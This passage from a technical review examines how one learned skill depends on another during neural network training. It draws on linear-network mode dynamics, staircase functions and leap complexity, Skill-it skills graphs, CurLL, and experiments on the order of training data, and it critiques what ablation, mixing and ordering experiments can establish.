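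The growth equation contradicts that reading, because the equation for the bird-fish mode contains only that mode's own strength and singular value, with no term for the animal-plant distinction. If an experimenter deletes the eight shared properties, the bird-fish mode still has a singular value of 1 and still reaches 75% at time 4. Its emergence time is therefore unchanged, or T(B, no A) = T(B, full). Deleting the oak and the rose would not delay it either, if time is counted in passes through the data.

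Two layers and unequal singular values together produce the stages. Saxe and colleagues also analysed a network with a single layer of weights, in which each mode follows *s*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)) if it starts at zero. Every mode then reaches half its final strength at the same time, about 0.69τ, so the same data produces no stages. The order of the stages can also change with the data. If birds and fish differ sharply enough, their contrast has a larger singular value than the broader one, and the network learns it first. Broad distinctions usually come first because more properties vary with them. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) used a larger hierarchy to study how the influence of training examples changes over time, and there too the network separates animals from plants before mammals from birds.

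### What the independence of the modes assumes

The exact result requires small initial weights, a small learning rate and uncorrelated inputs. The example's inputs are uncorrelated because each item has its own. Each mode must also start with its own direction in the middle layer, at right angles to the others. Ordinary random weights don't meet this last condition, so the directions overlap and the equations gain terms that Saxe and colleagues describe as competition between modes.

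They tested how much this matters on 32 items with 1,000 properties, generated from a five-level tree. Competition delayed learning, but the simulated curves stayed reasonably close to the formula. The curves for a network with a nonlinear middle layer did too. They warn that this result for the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem. If the inputs are correlated, as words in a text are, the course of learning no longer depends only on the table of items and properties.

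Competition matters more when the middle layer is too narrow. A network with two middle units learns only the two strongest modes, which in the example are the average and the animal-plant contrast, so it never learns to tell birds from fish. Removing a stronger mode would make room for a weaker one. An ablation could therefore make B emerge earlier, the opposite of what we would expect if A were a prerequisite for B.

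### Staircase functions

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) studies functions whose input is a long list of *d* numbers, each randomly +1 or −1. The output depends on only a few of these numbers, and the network has to find out which ones. The main comparison is between the product x₁x₂x₃ and the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the numbers at three positions somewhere in the list.

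The product is hard to learn because only all three positions together predict it. If x₁ is +1, the product is still +1 half the time, and the same is true if x₁ and x₂ are both +1. A list of 100 numbers contains 161,700 sets of three that could be the right one.

The lower terms of the staircase provide the missing information. A neuron in the middle layer starts with a small weight *w*ᵢ on each position. Training changes *w*ᵢ in proportion to the average product of the answer, xᵢ, and the slope of the neuron's response. At the start, the slope is nearly the same for every input, so the change depends almost entirely on the average of the answer times xᵢ. For the staircase, that average is 1 for x₁ and 0 for every other position, including x₂ and x₃. The weight *w*₁ therefore grows while the rest stay small.

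Once *w*₁ has grown, the slope of the neuron's response varies with x₁. The average for the second position now includes the average of the answer times x₁x₂, which is not zero because x₁x₂ is one of the answer's terms, so *w*₂ starts to grow at a rate proportional to *w*₁. When x₁ is +1, for example, the answer is 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which tends to be higher when x₂ is +1. Once both weights have grown, *w*₃ grows in the same way at a rate proportional to *w*₁*w*₂.

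With the product alone, each of the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. All three start near zero, so none can grow quickly until the others have. The initial weights are typically around 1/√*d*, so the product of two is around 1/*d*, which is 0.01 for *d* = 100 and 0.0001 for *d* = 10,000.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, calculated how long such a weak pull takes to have an effect. Each step uses one random example, so it also adds random noise to the weights. Over *T* steps, this noise stays smaller than the initial weights of 1/√*d* only if the step size is at most about 1/√(*dT*). But for the weights to grow when the target is a product of *k* signs, the step size times *T* must be at least about *d*^(*k*/2 − 1). Both conditions can hold only if *T* is at least about *d*^(*k* − 1),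 which is *d*² for a product of three.

### How many examples each function takes

A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new position. The staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has the property, and so does x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. The product x₁x₂x₃ lacks it because its only term introduces three positions at once. Abbe and colleagues proved in 2022 that a network can learn almost any function with the property from a number of examples proportional to *d*, but can't learn functions without it from that many. Methods that fit a linear model to features fixed in advance need on the order of *d*³ examples for both the product and the staircase.

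The proof applies to very wide two-layer networks trained in small steps, using each example only once. The signs must be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the number of positions that matter must stay fixed as *d* grows. "Almost any" excludes some symmetric functions that have the property. For example, the three positions in x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ are interchangeable, so the network learns the same weight for each and then needs many more steps to separate them.

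The 2023 paper extends the idea to larger jumps. The leap of a function is the largest number of new positions that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function of leap *L* takes about *d*^max(*L* − 1, 1) steps to learn, up to logarithmic factors. The table applies this formula to the staircase and to the functions left after removing one or both of its lower terms.

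| Function | Leap | Steps, ignoring constants | With *d* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | *d* | 1,000 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | *d* × logarithmic factors | 1,000 × logarithmic factors |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | *d* × logarithmic factors | 1,000 × logarithmic factors |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | *d*² × logarithmic factors | 1,000,000 × logarithmic factors |

They proved a version of this for certain nested products, with inputs drawn from a bell curve instead of random signs. The proof uses a modified training procedure that fits one layer at a time and limits the size of the weights. For random signs it remains a conjecture, supported by simulations with ordinary training. In one simulation, the network had to learn a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 signs, out of 100 input signs. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped, as the network learned the products from shortest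 to longest.

### Removing the earlier component

The two learners differ in what controls how fast the later component grows. In the linear network, the growth rate depends only on that component's own strength and singular value. In the staircase, it also depends on the size of the weights the network acquired while learning the earlier terms. In both cases, checkpoints show A rising, the loss leveling off, and B rising later, because they don't separate the growth rate by cause.

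Removing A affects the two learners differently. The linear network learns B at the same time as it would have with A. In the staircase, suppose B is the product of three signs and A is the two lower terms. With *d* = 1,000, learning B takes on the order of a thousand steps with A and a million without it. B is still learned eventually, so A only facilitates it, but A would look like a strict prerequisite in an experiment that stopped at 50,000 steps.

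Removing only one of the lower terms has a much smaller effect, as the middle rows of the table show. The 2022 result seems to contradict this, since x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ lacks the merged-staircase property, but that result describes the limit of very large *d*, where the weights on x₂ and x₃ start at zero and stay there. In a network of ordinary size, these weights start slightly above or below zero and reinforce each other's growth. Removing the term then lengthens training only by logarithmic factors, which an experiment could easily miss.

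The staircase can also give the learner more than one way to reach B. Suppose the function is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with unequal coefficients to avoid the symmetric exceptions. Removing either x₂ or x₁x₂ leaves the leap at 1, because the learner can still find the second position from the other term. Removing both raises the leap to 2.

How much B depends on A also varies with the method of learning. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can efficiently find the positions in a product of signs without any lower terms, as long as the answers contain no errors. Even for neural networks, the *d*² figure assumes that training uses each example once. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a network that reuses its examples needs only about *d*^max(*L*/2, 1) examples. For the product of three signs and *d* = 1,000, that is about 32,000 instead of a million.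 Ablation studies often train language models for several passes through the data (Dai and colleagues used 40), so the models may need fewer extra examples to make up for a missing component than the single-pass formula implies.

These removals also differ from filtering text, which deletes whole sentences. Taking x₁ out of the staircase changes the answer to every example but leaves the number of examples the same. The calculations therefore correspond to a perfect ablation, which removes all the evidence for A and none for B.

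### Staged learning in larger networks

Both cases are examples of saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the loss is nearly flat in most directions but falls in at least one. Progress slows near one saddle, speeds up as training moves away from it, and slows again near another. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of this pattern for linear networks and for nonlinear networks with two layers on particular data, and calls the full course of training in deeper networks an open problem. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that nobody has fully established that the pattern explains how these heads come to specialise in realistic transformers.

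*Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a small attention model that starts with very small weights. In the first stage, the weights outside the attention block quickly settle into a simple structure, while those inside it stay close to their initial size. The attention weights have almost no gradient when all the weights are near zero, which is similar to what holds back *w*₂ in the staircase. Attention in this model therefore seems to depend on the other weights growing first. This dependence is between parts of a network, so it doesn't show which concepts depend on which.

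Transformers may also have trouble with products that lack lower terms. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes research on functions of signs, including products, in which transformers favoured simple functions so strongly that researchers could construct noisy datasets the transformers failed to learn. It also describes a finding that other standard networks make gradual progress towards the product while the loss is flat. A checkpoint from a plateau may therefore contain part of B even though B's test score hasn't changed.

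Theorists have also studied when a curriculum, which presents easier material first, provably speeds up learning. For example, if a network learns x₁ + x₁x₂ before it sees the product x₁x₂x₃, it should only have to find the position of x₃. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reviews such results and finds that curricula can provably help in pretraining, but only with specially designed data, specialised architectures or unusual training procedures. In one result, a transformer efficiently learned to apply several functions in succession when the researchers both introduced the data and trained the layers in stages. It is therefore unclear whether reordering ordinary text would help a standard model.

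A curriculum can also help when no skill depends on another. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) studies a network with a single layer, which has no intermediate features to build on. In every setting considered, the best order was easy examples before hard ones, once the learning rate had been adjusted to suit that order. The paper's explanation is that harder examples benefit from a lower learning rate. In a real training run the learning rate usually falls over time, so moving a set of sentences later also changes how strongly the model learns from them. The random control for reordering helps separate this effect from dependence.

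*Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) claims a more general theorem. A curriculum takes fewer steps if the easy problem is better behaved numerically and its best weights are closer to the hard problem's best weights than the starting weights are, by a set margin. The general idea is plausible, but the distance condition looks too weak by itself. A model could finish the easy stage barely closer to the hard problem's best weights than when it started, and the easy stage would then take more steps than it saved.

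Text differs from both solvable models in ways that affect dependence. The signs in a staircase are independent, so when the lower terms are missing, nothing else reveals which positions matter. In text, words are heavily correlated, and a grammatical construction usually shares parts with many others. If those shared parts act like lower terms, a language model will often have several ways to learn a concept, and removing one may have little effect. It is also unclear what the singular value or the leap of a concept like subject-verb agreement would be, so neither theory can yet predict how long removing one construction would delay learning another.

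## Mixing skills to measure which ones help which

Researchers can measure how much learning one skill helps a language model learn another by training models on different mixtures of data. Chen and colleagues did this in *Skill-it!*, and defined "prerequisite" in a way that an experiment can check. They took the idea from 1960s education research, in which psychologists broke tasks such as solving a linear equation into simpler skills, starting with recognising symbols. Chen and colleagues studied a small language model instead of students, and tested whether adding examples of skill A to examples of skill B helps the model learn B.

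### The definition and the fixed budget

They define a skill as a unit of behaviour with its own set of examples, where training on some of the examples improves the model's predictions on the rest. The model has learned the skill when its loss on unseen examples falls to a set value. The skills graph has an arrow from A to B if the model needs no more examples in total to learn B from an equal mixture of A and B than from B alone.

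The definition counts the total amount of data, so every example of A takes the place of an example of B. Suppose a model needs 10,000 examples to learn B when it trains on nothing else. With the mixture, it has to learn B from no more than 10,000 examples, half of which are examples of A. For that to work, A's examples must be about as useful for learning B as the B examples they replace. Chen and colleagues contrast this with TaskWeb, a graph of 22 language tasks, which only measures whether extra data from A helps with B. An arrow in the skills graph is therefore fairly good evidence that A's data helps, but a missing arrow is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since A's examples may help, but less than the ones they replaced.

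To find the arrows, Chen and colleagues train a model on B alone for a fixed number of steps and record how far its loss on B falls. Then they train the original model for the same number of steps on the mixture of A and B. If the loss on B falls further, they draw an arrow from A to B, usually with a strength proportional to the difference. Testing every pair this way takes many runs, so they also use an approximation with one run per skill. They train the model on A alone and draw an arrow from A to every other skill whose loss falls.

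The approximation tests only whether training on A lowers the loss on B, without comparing A's examples with B's. Suppose the loss on B starts at 3.0 and falls to 2.9 after training on A, but to 2.0 after training on B. The approximation draws an arrow from A to B, whereas the full procedure draws one only if training on the mixture brings the loss below 2.0. The drop of 0.1 might just mean that the model has learned the layout of the prompts.

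### What the mixtures did

For most of these experiments, Chen and colleagues continued training GPT-Neo, a published language model with 125 million parameters. One dataset, LEGO, consists of logic puzzles. Each puzzle defines five variables in scrambled order and asks for the value of one of them. In one puzzle, r is 1, y is the opposite of r, b is the opposite of y, m equals b, and q equals m. Skill 1 is giving the value of the first variable in the chain, r, and skill 3 is giving the value of the third, b. One can work out b by going from r = 1 to y = 0 and then to b = 1.

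In the second dataset, each problem is to find one digit of the sum of two three-digit numbers, and finding each digit counts as a separate skill. The third, Natural Instructions, is a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. One of its skills is writing questions in Spanish. Chen and colleagues mixed data for this skill with data for writing questions in English and answering questions in both languages.

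The table shows four of the comparisons. The last column follows from the equal shares in each mixture. In the tree puzzles, two variables are defined from the same parent, and the fourth variable is defined from the second.

| Skill tested | Mixed with | Training needed, compared with the tested skill alone | Examples of the tested skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third variable in a chain | First and second variables | 35.9% fewer steps | 79% fewer |
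| Ones digit of a sum | Tens digit | 32% fewer steps | 66% fewer |
| Writing questions in Spanish | Three related tasks | Same steps, 4.1% lower loss | 75% fewer |
| Fourth variable in a tree | Second variable | 29% more steps | 36% fewer |

The first three mixtures did better even though they contained far fewer examples of the tested skill. When a mixture added more than one skill, the result doesn't show which one was responsible. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude from the chain result only that skill 1 or skill 2 has an arrow to skill 3.

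Whether the tree puzzles have an arrow depends on which data is counted. The model needed 2,100 steps to learn the fourth variable alone and 2,700 steps with the mixture, so counting all the data gives no arrow. But only half the data in those 2,700 steps was about the fourth variable, and there is an arrow if only that half is counted. Chen and colleagues use the total in their definition, but when they describe how they drew the LEGO and addition graphs, they count only the data for B, while the captions of those graphs give steps. An arrow in those graphs could therefore be a weaker claim than the definition implies.

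The comparison also lacks a control that mixes B with an unrelated skill, which would serve the same purpose as the random control in a removal experiment. Without one, some of the benefit could come from variety in the data rather than from A specifically. Variety can't fully explain the puzzle results, though, because some mixtures helped and others didn't.

### Logical dependence and learning dependence

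The addition result is the most surprising, because practice with the tens digit helped the model learn the ones digit. Finding the ones digit of 106 + 71 requires only adding 6 and 1, whereas the tens digit can depend on the ones digits, because they may produce a carry.

Skill B depends logically on skill A if any correct method for B has to include A. B depends on A in learning if training on A changes how fast or how well a model learns B. Logical dependence is a fact about the task, while dependence in learning also varies with the model, its training and the data. In the addition experiment, the tens digit depends logically on the ones digit, but training on the tens digit helped the model learn the ones digit. A skills graph based on the rules of arithmetic would have omitted this effect.

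Chen and colleagues don't explain the benefit. Their model learned the hundreds digit fastest and had the most trouble with the ones digit, and they note that earlier research also found that models don't always learn the ones digit first. One plausible explanation is that both skills use the same table of digit sums. If the digits are random, the ones column produces no carry in 55% of problems. The tens digit is then the sum of two digits, minus ten if necessary, which is the same rule as for the ones digit. In the other 45%, the model has to recognise that the ones digits add up to ten or more, which also gives it practice with those digits. If this is right, the two skills share a component, and neither is part of the other.

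The puzzles seem to include examples of the opposite case, where B depends logically on A but mixing in A's data doesn't help. Mixing skill 3 with skill 4 produced about the same loss on skill 4 as training on skill 4 alone, even though the fourth variable in a chain is one step beyond the third, which should make skill 3 the best preparation. Mixing in skill 2 did lower the loss on skill 4. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the skills graph can differ from the chain of reasoning.

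The result for skill 2 supports them, but the result for skill 3 is less informative than it looks. The loss on skill 4 stayed at around 0.7 in both runs of that comparison, which is close to the loss from guessing between 0 and 1 (ln 2, or about 0.69). Neither run had made real progress on skill 4 when it ended, so skill 3 might still help in a longer run.

The staircase functions suggest why skill 2 might help more than skill 3. If +1 stands for "true" or "equals" and −1 for "false" or "the opposite of", the value of the fourth variable is a product of four signs, x₁x₂x₃x₄. Skill 2 is x₁x₂ and skill 3 is x₁x₂x₃. A model that trains on skills 2 and 4 can find the first two signs together and then the other two, which is a leap of 2. With skills 3 and 4, it has to find three signs at once, a leap of 3 that should take much longer. The comparison is loose, because the model also has to work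 out which variable refers to which, and the answer to each puzzle is one product instead of a sum. Still, it fits the results and implies that the best preparation for a skill may not be the step just before it.

### What an arrow can establish

An arrow from A to B is evidence that learning A helps the model learn B, but it doesn't show that B requires A. In the chain experiment, the model also reached the target loss when it trained only on questions about the third variable, though it took longer. It may have learned to work out the first two variables anyway, since every puzzle contains the whole chain. The comparison measures only the loss on skill 3, so it can't show whether that happened.

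The method would also have trouble distinguishing a strict prerequisite from a skill that merely helps. In the LEGO and addition graphs, an arrow gets a strength of 0.5 whether the mixture reduces the data needed by 5% or by 90%. If a model could learn B from the mixture but never from B's data alone, that arrow would presumably get 0.5 too.

The phrase "no more data" in the definition also causes a problem because it includes ties. Suppose a researcher randomly splits the examples of one skill into halves, A and B. The examples are interchangeable, so the mixture is exactly as good as B alone. The definition therefore puts an arrow in each direction, though A and B are the same skill under two names. Chen and colleagues use a random split as their example of a complete graph, in which every skill has an arrow to every other. They exclude such cases by requiring that the graph of an ordered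 skill set be neither complete nor empty. This requirement applies only to the set as a whole, so two of its skills could still be duplicates. The full procedure draws an arrow only if the mixture does strictly better, so the result for duplicates would depend on chance.

Arrows in both directions can also occur between distinct skills. In the tree puzzles, training on either of the two variables with the same parent lowered the loss on the other, though neither is needed to work out the other. This is probably because both depend on the parent. A skills graph therefore doesn't always give an order for teaching the skills.

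Another problem is that GPT-Neo had already trained on a lot of text. If it had learned A by then, adding A's examples would do little for B, and the arrow would be missing even if no model could learn B without A. This probably matters little for puzzles in an invented format and more for skills such as writing questions in English. Each arrow describes what A's data adds for a particular model at a particular point in its training. To find out whether B depends on A from the start, researchers would have to train models from scratch.

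### How the graph depends on the choice of skills

Chen and colleagues also drew graphs for three collections of text. They divided Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers, into 38 skills, mostly by the main verb of the instruction, such as "list" or "edit". The graph had 97.4% of the possible arrows. For the Pile of Law, a collection of legal and administrative documents, they treated each of 31 sources as a skill, and the graph had 3.9% of the possible arrows. For Natural Instructions, they used categories of task as skills, and the graph had 42.7%.

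They interpret a nearly complete graph as a sign that the categories don't matter for training. Consistent with this, sampling evenly across Alpaca's verbs lowered the loss by only 0.007 compared with random sampling. A nearly empty graph suggests that the best way to learn a skill is to train on that skill alone. There is reason to choose data according to the arrows only when the graph falls between these extremes.

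All three figures come from the approximation, so they show how often training on one category lowers the loss on another, not how often a mixture beats training on B alone. The Alpaca graph may contain every possible link between different verbs. If each verb's link to itself counts as missing, such a graph has a density of 1,406 out of 1,444, or 97.4%. The Natural Instructions figure is probably higher than it would be for a typical set of categories, because Chen and colleagues chose the graph's 23 categories for having the most links. The difference between Alpaca and the Pile of Law is too large for these details to explain, but the two datasets differ in how their text was divided into categories as well as in the kind of text they contain.

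Whether A helps B therefore depends partly on how the researcher defines the two. "Edit" and "rewrite" are separate categories in Alpaca, but a model may use much the same abilities for both. Dividing legal texts by source groups them by who wrote them, which may have little to do with what a model has to learn.

Chen and colleagues tried to recover the skills from the data, using the LEGO puzzles, where they already knew the correct grouping. They first grouped the puzzles by the similarity of the model's internal representations, which assigned at most 38.4% of them to the correct one of five skills, compared with about 20% for guessing. They then recorded the loss on each puzzle at 120 checkpoints in each of 10 runs and grouped puzzles with similar learning curves. This raised the figure to 61.0%, so puzzles that test the same skill tend to have similar curves, but many were still grouped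 incorrectly.

### Testing the graph by using it to choose data

If the arrows are accurate, they should help researchers choose better training data. The Skill-it algorithm starts with a mixture based on the graph and adjusts it in rounds. In simplified form, skill *i*'s share of the next round is proportional to exp(η Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*L*ⱼ), where *L*ⱼ is the current loss on skill *j*, *A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from *i* to *j*, and η controls how strongly these losses affect the mixture. A skill gets a larger share when it has strong arrows to skills that the model hasn't learned yet.

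On the LEGO puzzles, the algorithm reached an average accuracy of 99.3%, compared with 62.1% for random sampling. Most of that gap came from an imbalance in the random sample, not from the arrows. The sample was drawn from a set with five times as many examples of skill 5 as of skill 1, and giving every skill an equal share raised the accuracy to 98.5%. The algorithm's advantage was mainly speed, since halfway through training it was at least 8.3 points ahead of every alternative.

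The algorithm also adjusts to losses, so its speed could come from that instead of the graph. Chen and colleagues checked this by removing only the arrows between skills. On the LEGO puzzles, this raised the loss on every skill, which is the study's best evidence that the arrows contain useful information. On addition, it made little difference on average.

The benefits were smaller on ordinary language tasks. For the 23 categories of Natural Instructions, the average loss was 2.103 with the graph, 2.115 with equal shares and 2.173 with random sampling. The graph's advantage over equal shares is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.03 for each average. The advantage was similarly small when the smaller model's graph was used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (1.883 compared with 1.907 for equal shares).

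Another test used 59 categories to prepare a model for 12 others that it never trained on. Sampling equally from every category with an arrow to one of the 12 did worse on all 12 than random sampling. The full algorithm, which also uses the strengths of the arrows, did slightly better than random sampling on average. Knowing only which arrows exist was therefore not enough to choose good data.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on RedPajama, a corpus with seven sources. They report higher accuracy after 1 billion tokens with the algorithm's mixture than after 3 billion tokens drawn equally from the sources. But the averages over eight tests were 64.4% and 64.3%, a difference too small to be much evidence about the graph.

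Teaching the LEGO skills in sequence worked much worse than mixing them. Chen and colleagues ranked the skills by the model's average loss and introduced them from easiest to hardest, with some of the previous skill's examples mixed in. Average accuracy was 61.3%, and on skills 3 to 5 the model was close to guessing. Skills 1 and 2 may help the model with skill 3 when it practises them together, but that doesn't mean it should finish the easier skills first.

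### Links based on school curricula

*CurLL* takes its skills from a United States learning framework for children under five and the Cambridge primary curriculum for older children. It divides more than 1,300 detailed skills into five stages that end at about age ten. The curricula supply the skills and stages, but a language model, Gemma 3, predicted which skills are prerequisites for others. For example, it gave the highest strength, 5, to a link from counting up to 20 objects to adding and subtracting numbers of up to three digits.

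To check the links, the researchers counted those between stages and found that most ran from an earlier stage to a later one. This is weak support for the links, because the descriptions given to Gemma 3 apparently included each skill's stage, so the model may have based the direction of the links on the order of the stages alone.

The researchers trained models on whole stages, so they didn't test the links one by one. They used a language model to write 23.4 billion tokens of text for the five stages, then trained models with 135 million parameters from scratch. On the test for the last stage, scored out of 15, a model trained only on that stage scored 9.82. A model trained on all five stages mixed together scored 9.79, and one trained on the stages in sequence scored 10.44.

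The model trained only on the last stage did about as well as the one trained on the mixture, which saw more than three times as much text, so the earlier stages were not strictly necessary for that score. The last stage's text may still teach many earlier skills, so the result is weak evidence about whether any one skill depends on another. Training on the stages in sequence improved the score, but that model also finished its training on the text closest to the test. It scored 11.56 on the first stage, compared with 12.73 for the mixture, so it had forgotten some of what it learned earlier. Separating the benefit of earlier skills from the benefit of extra training would require a run that replaced the earlier stages with the same amount of unrelated text.

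*CurLL* uses the predicted links between skills to explain the forgetting. The most forgotten first-stage skill was physical and motor development, which had few links to later skills. But the later stages come from an academic curriculum, so their text probably gives little practice in that skill. A model could forget it for that reason even if all the predicted links were wrong. *CurLL* proposes using the links to test whether learning one skill improves another, which would require mixing or removing the data for individual pairs of skills.

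Some research from 2026 also draws graphs of skills, but for AI agents that choose from a library of ready-made procedures. A dependency in these graphs usually means that one procedure produces something another needs as input, so it describes how procedures work together, not how a model learns. *SE-GoS* (2026) updates such a graph from records of agents' work. To link two procedures, it considers the order of use and also requires the first one's output to match the second one's input, but about two thirds of the 1,000 procedures in its library lack the descriptions needed for this check. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) is also limited by its library, which has no human-made list of prerequisites to show how many links the method misses.

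## Changing the order of the training data

To test whether a model benefits from seeing A's data before B's, researchers can train several models on exactly the same examples in different orders. Every model sees the same amount of A's data, so that amount can't explain why one learns B and another doesn't. Mixing the two sets of data can show that A's data helps a model learn B, but not whether seeing it first helps.

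In this section, order means which examples the model sees earlier in training. Whether one concept should come before another is a separate question from how to order the steps within a single example, though that order can matter too. An, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training*, rearranged the steps within each training proof and found an 11% difference in how often models could prove theorems.

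### The same data in three orders

The simplest design has three runs: A then B, B then A, and both mixed together from the start. Suppose A's data and B's data each fill 20,000 training steps, and B's data can't teach the model A. The table shows how many steps' worth of B's data the model needs before it passes B's test. The last column adds a run that starts with unrelated text instead of A. All the numbers are invented.

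| | B then A | A then B | A and B mixed | Unrelated text then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does not help with B | 16,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| A facilitates B | 16,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| A is a strict prerequisite of B | never | 7,000 | 9,000 | never |

If the model passes B's test in the first half of the B-then-A run, it has learned B before seeing any of A's data, so A is not a strict prerequisite. If it passes only when A's data comes first or is mixed in, something in A's data was probably necessary. In the bottom row, the B-then-A model never learns B, because B's data ends before the model has learned A. It would learn B late if B's examples continued alongside A's.

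Comparing A then B with B then A can't by itself show that A helps with B. In the top row, the model needs 4,000 fewer steps of B's data when A comes first, even though A doesn't help with B. By the second block, the model has already learned common words and simple grammar, which it would have learned from any text. The run that starts with unrelated text also needs 4,000 fewer steps.

However, that run no longer contains the same data as the others. A better design trains every model on the same three blocks, A, B and unrelated text (R), and compares the order A, B, R with the order R, B, A. Both models then reach B after the same number of steps, and the only planned difference between them while they train on B is whether A or R came first.

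The mixed run shows whether the model has to learn A before it starts on B. In the table, the model needs slightly more of B's data in the mixed run than in the A-then-B run, because it hasn't yet learned A when it sees the first examples of B. But in real experiments mixing can help, and the model in Chen and colleagues' study learned logic puzzles much better mixed than in sequence.

### Why sorting a general corpus is a weak test

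Researchers rarely have separate blocks for A and B. More often, they sort the texts in a large general corpus by difficulty score. But every part of the sorted corpus still contains some of A.

For example, suppose a corpus has 300 billion tokens, or about 12 billion sentences, and one sentence in a thousand contains A. Even if sorting leaves only 1% of those 12 million sentences in the first tenth of training, the model will train on 120,000 examples of A in that time, which may well be enough to learn it. If the model then learns B at the usual time, the experiment hasn't shown that it can learn B without first learning A.

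A delay in learning B would also be hard to interpret, because sorting moves thousands of constructions, topics and styles at once, and any of them could cause the delay. A sorted corpus can therefore show that order affects B, but not that B depends on A in particular. To show that dependence, the first block has to exclude A entirely, and a manipulation check has to confirm that the model hasn't learned A by the end of that block.

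### Curricula from simple to complex

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether starting with simple sentences helps a network learn language. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, to predict the next word in an artificial language with relative clauses. The network failed when it trained on the full language from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the full language when he limited its memory at first, and he suggested that children's limited memory might help them in the same way. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut disputed this in 1999. Their networks learned similar languages at least as well when they trained on the full language from the start, and starting with simple sentences hurt more as the language became more like English. They suspected that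 Elman's network had failed because of its training settings, including its very small initial weights, rather than because the language had to be learned from simple sentences first.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested curricula on a much larger scale. They trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, computer code, scientific papers and other text. They cut the text into samples of 2,048 tokens and used the same samples in every run. The models had between 14 million and 410 million parameters, and for two of the orders they also trained a model with 1 billion.

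One order was random, and each of the others sorted the samples from lowest to highest score on some measure. Age of acquisition is the average age at which people learn the words in the sample. Word frequency is the average log frequency of the sample's words, so this order puts rare words first. Verb variation is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. For example, a sample with 100 verbs, 50 of them different, scores 50/10, or 5.

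Samples with higher scores tended to have higher loss, so by that measure all three orders ran from easy to hard. But much of the "easy" text was computer code, tables and markup, partly because words missing from the reference lists count as zero. At the other end, the samples with the most verb variation included vocabulary lists of Spanish verbs with English translations.

The order of the samples made little difference to scores on most BLiMP tests but a large difference on a few. One covers a kind of wh-question, where a model should prefer "Ann found the cup that Tom might buy" to "Ann found what Tom might buy the cup". Another covers phrases such as "at least two", which sound wrong after "no", as in "No boy ate at least two pears". The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right at the end of training.

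| Test | Order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-questions | Verb variation | 54.6 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| Wh-questions | Random | 42.4 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| "At least" phrases | Word frequency | 35.5 | 62.6 | 43.8 | 80.5 | 89.1 |
| "At least" phrases | Verb variation | 31.4 | 47.4 | 71.5 | 77.6 | 86.6 |
| "At least" phrases | Random | 61.9 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |

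The verb-variation order raised the wh-question score by about 9 points on average across the five model sizes. Nearly all of this gain came from the three smallest models, and the 410-million-parameter model scored slightly lower than with random order. Verb variation also added between 4 and 5 points on verbs that take an object, such as "break" but not "appear". The word-frequency order lowered the score on "at least" phrases by 14 points. Ordering by age of acquisition had no consistent effect, so there is no sign that these models benefit from training on words in the order that children learn them.

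These differences are weak evidence about when a model learns wh-questions. With a pass mark of 80%, no model below 410 million parameters learned them in either of the orders in the table, and the largest model learned them in both. The smallest model only went from below chance to slightly above it. Some of the variation is probably also noise. With the data in random order, the 160-million-parameter model did almost 10 points better on the "at least" phrases than the 410-million-parameter model, although larger models usually do better.

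Elgaar and Amiri suggest that ordering the data by verb variation helps with wh-questions because the model sees varied verbs early. But their curriculum starts with the samples with the least verb variation, so this explanation fits the reverse order better. They also suggest that the frequency order hurts on quantifiers because it begins with code and formulaic text, which contain few natural sentences. This is more plausible, since the verb-variation order begins with similar material and also lowered scores on the quantifier test, by about 13 points.

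The gains may also reflect training stability more than grammar. Up to 60 billion tokens, the different orders gave similar results. Later in training, the loss of the small models with random order began to rise, and a few patterns came to dominate the readout that produces their token scores. The sorted orders avoided most of this. A small model trained on sorted data could therefore score higher at the end because it lost less of what it had learned, even if it had learned nothing sooner.

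To check whether direction mattered, Elgaar and Amiri trained a 31-million-parameter model on the verb-variation order in reverse. The model didn't have the accuracy advantage that the original order gave on eight general benchmarks, so it's unlikely that just any sorted order would have worked as well. But reversing the samples also reverses the order of their sources. The frequency order, for example, has more GitHub code early and more web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that they can't separate difficulty from source, and propose sorting the samples within each source instead.

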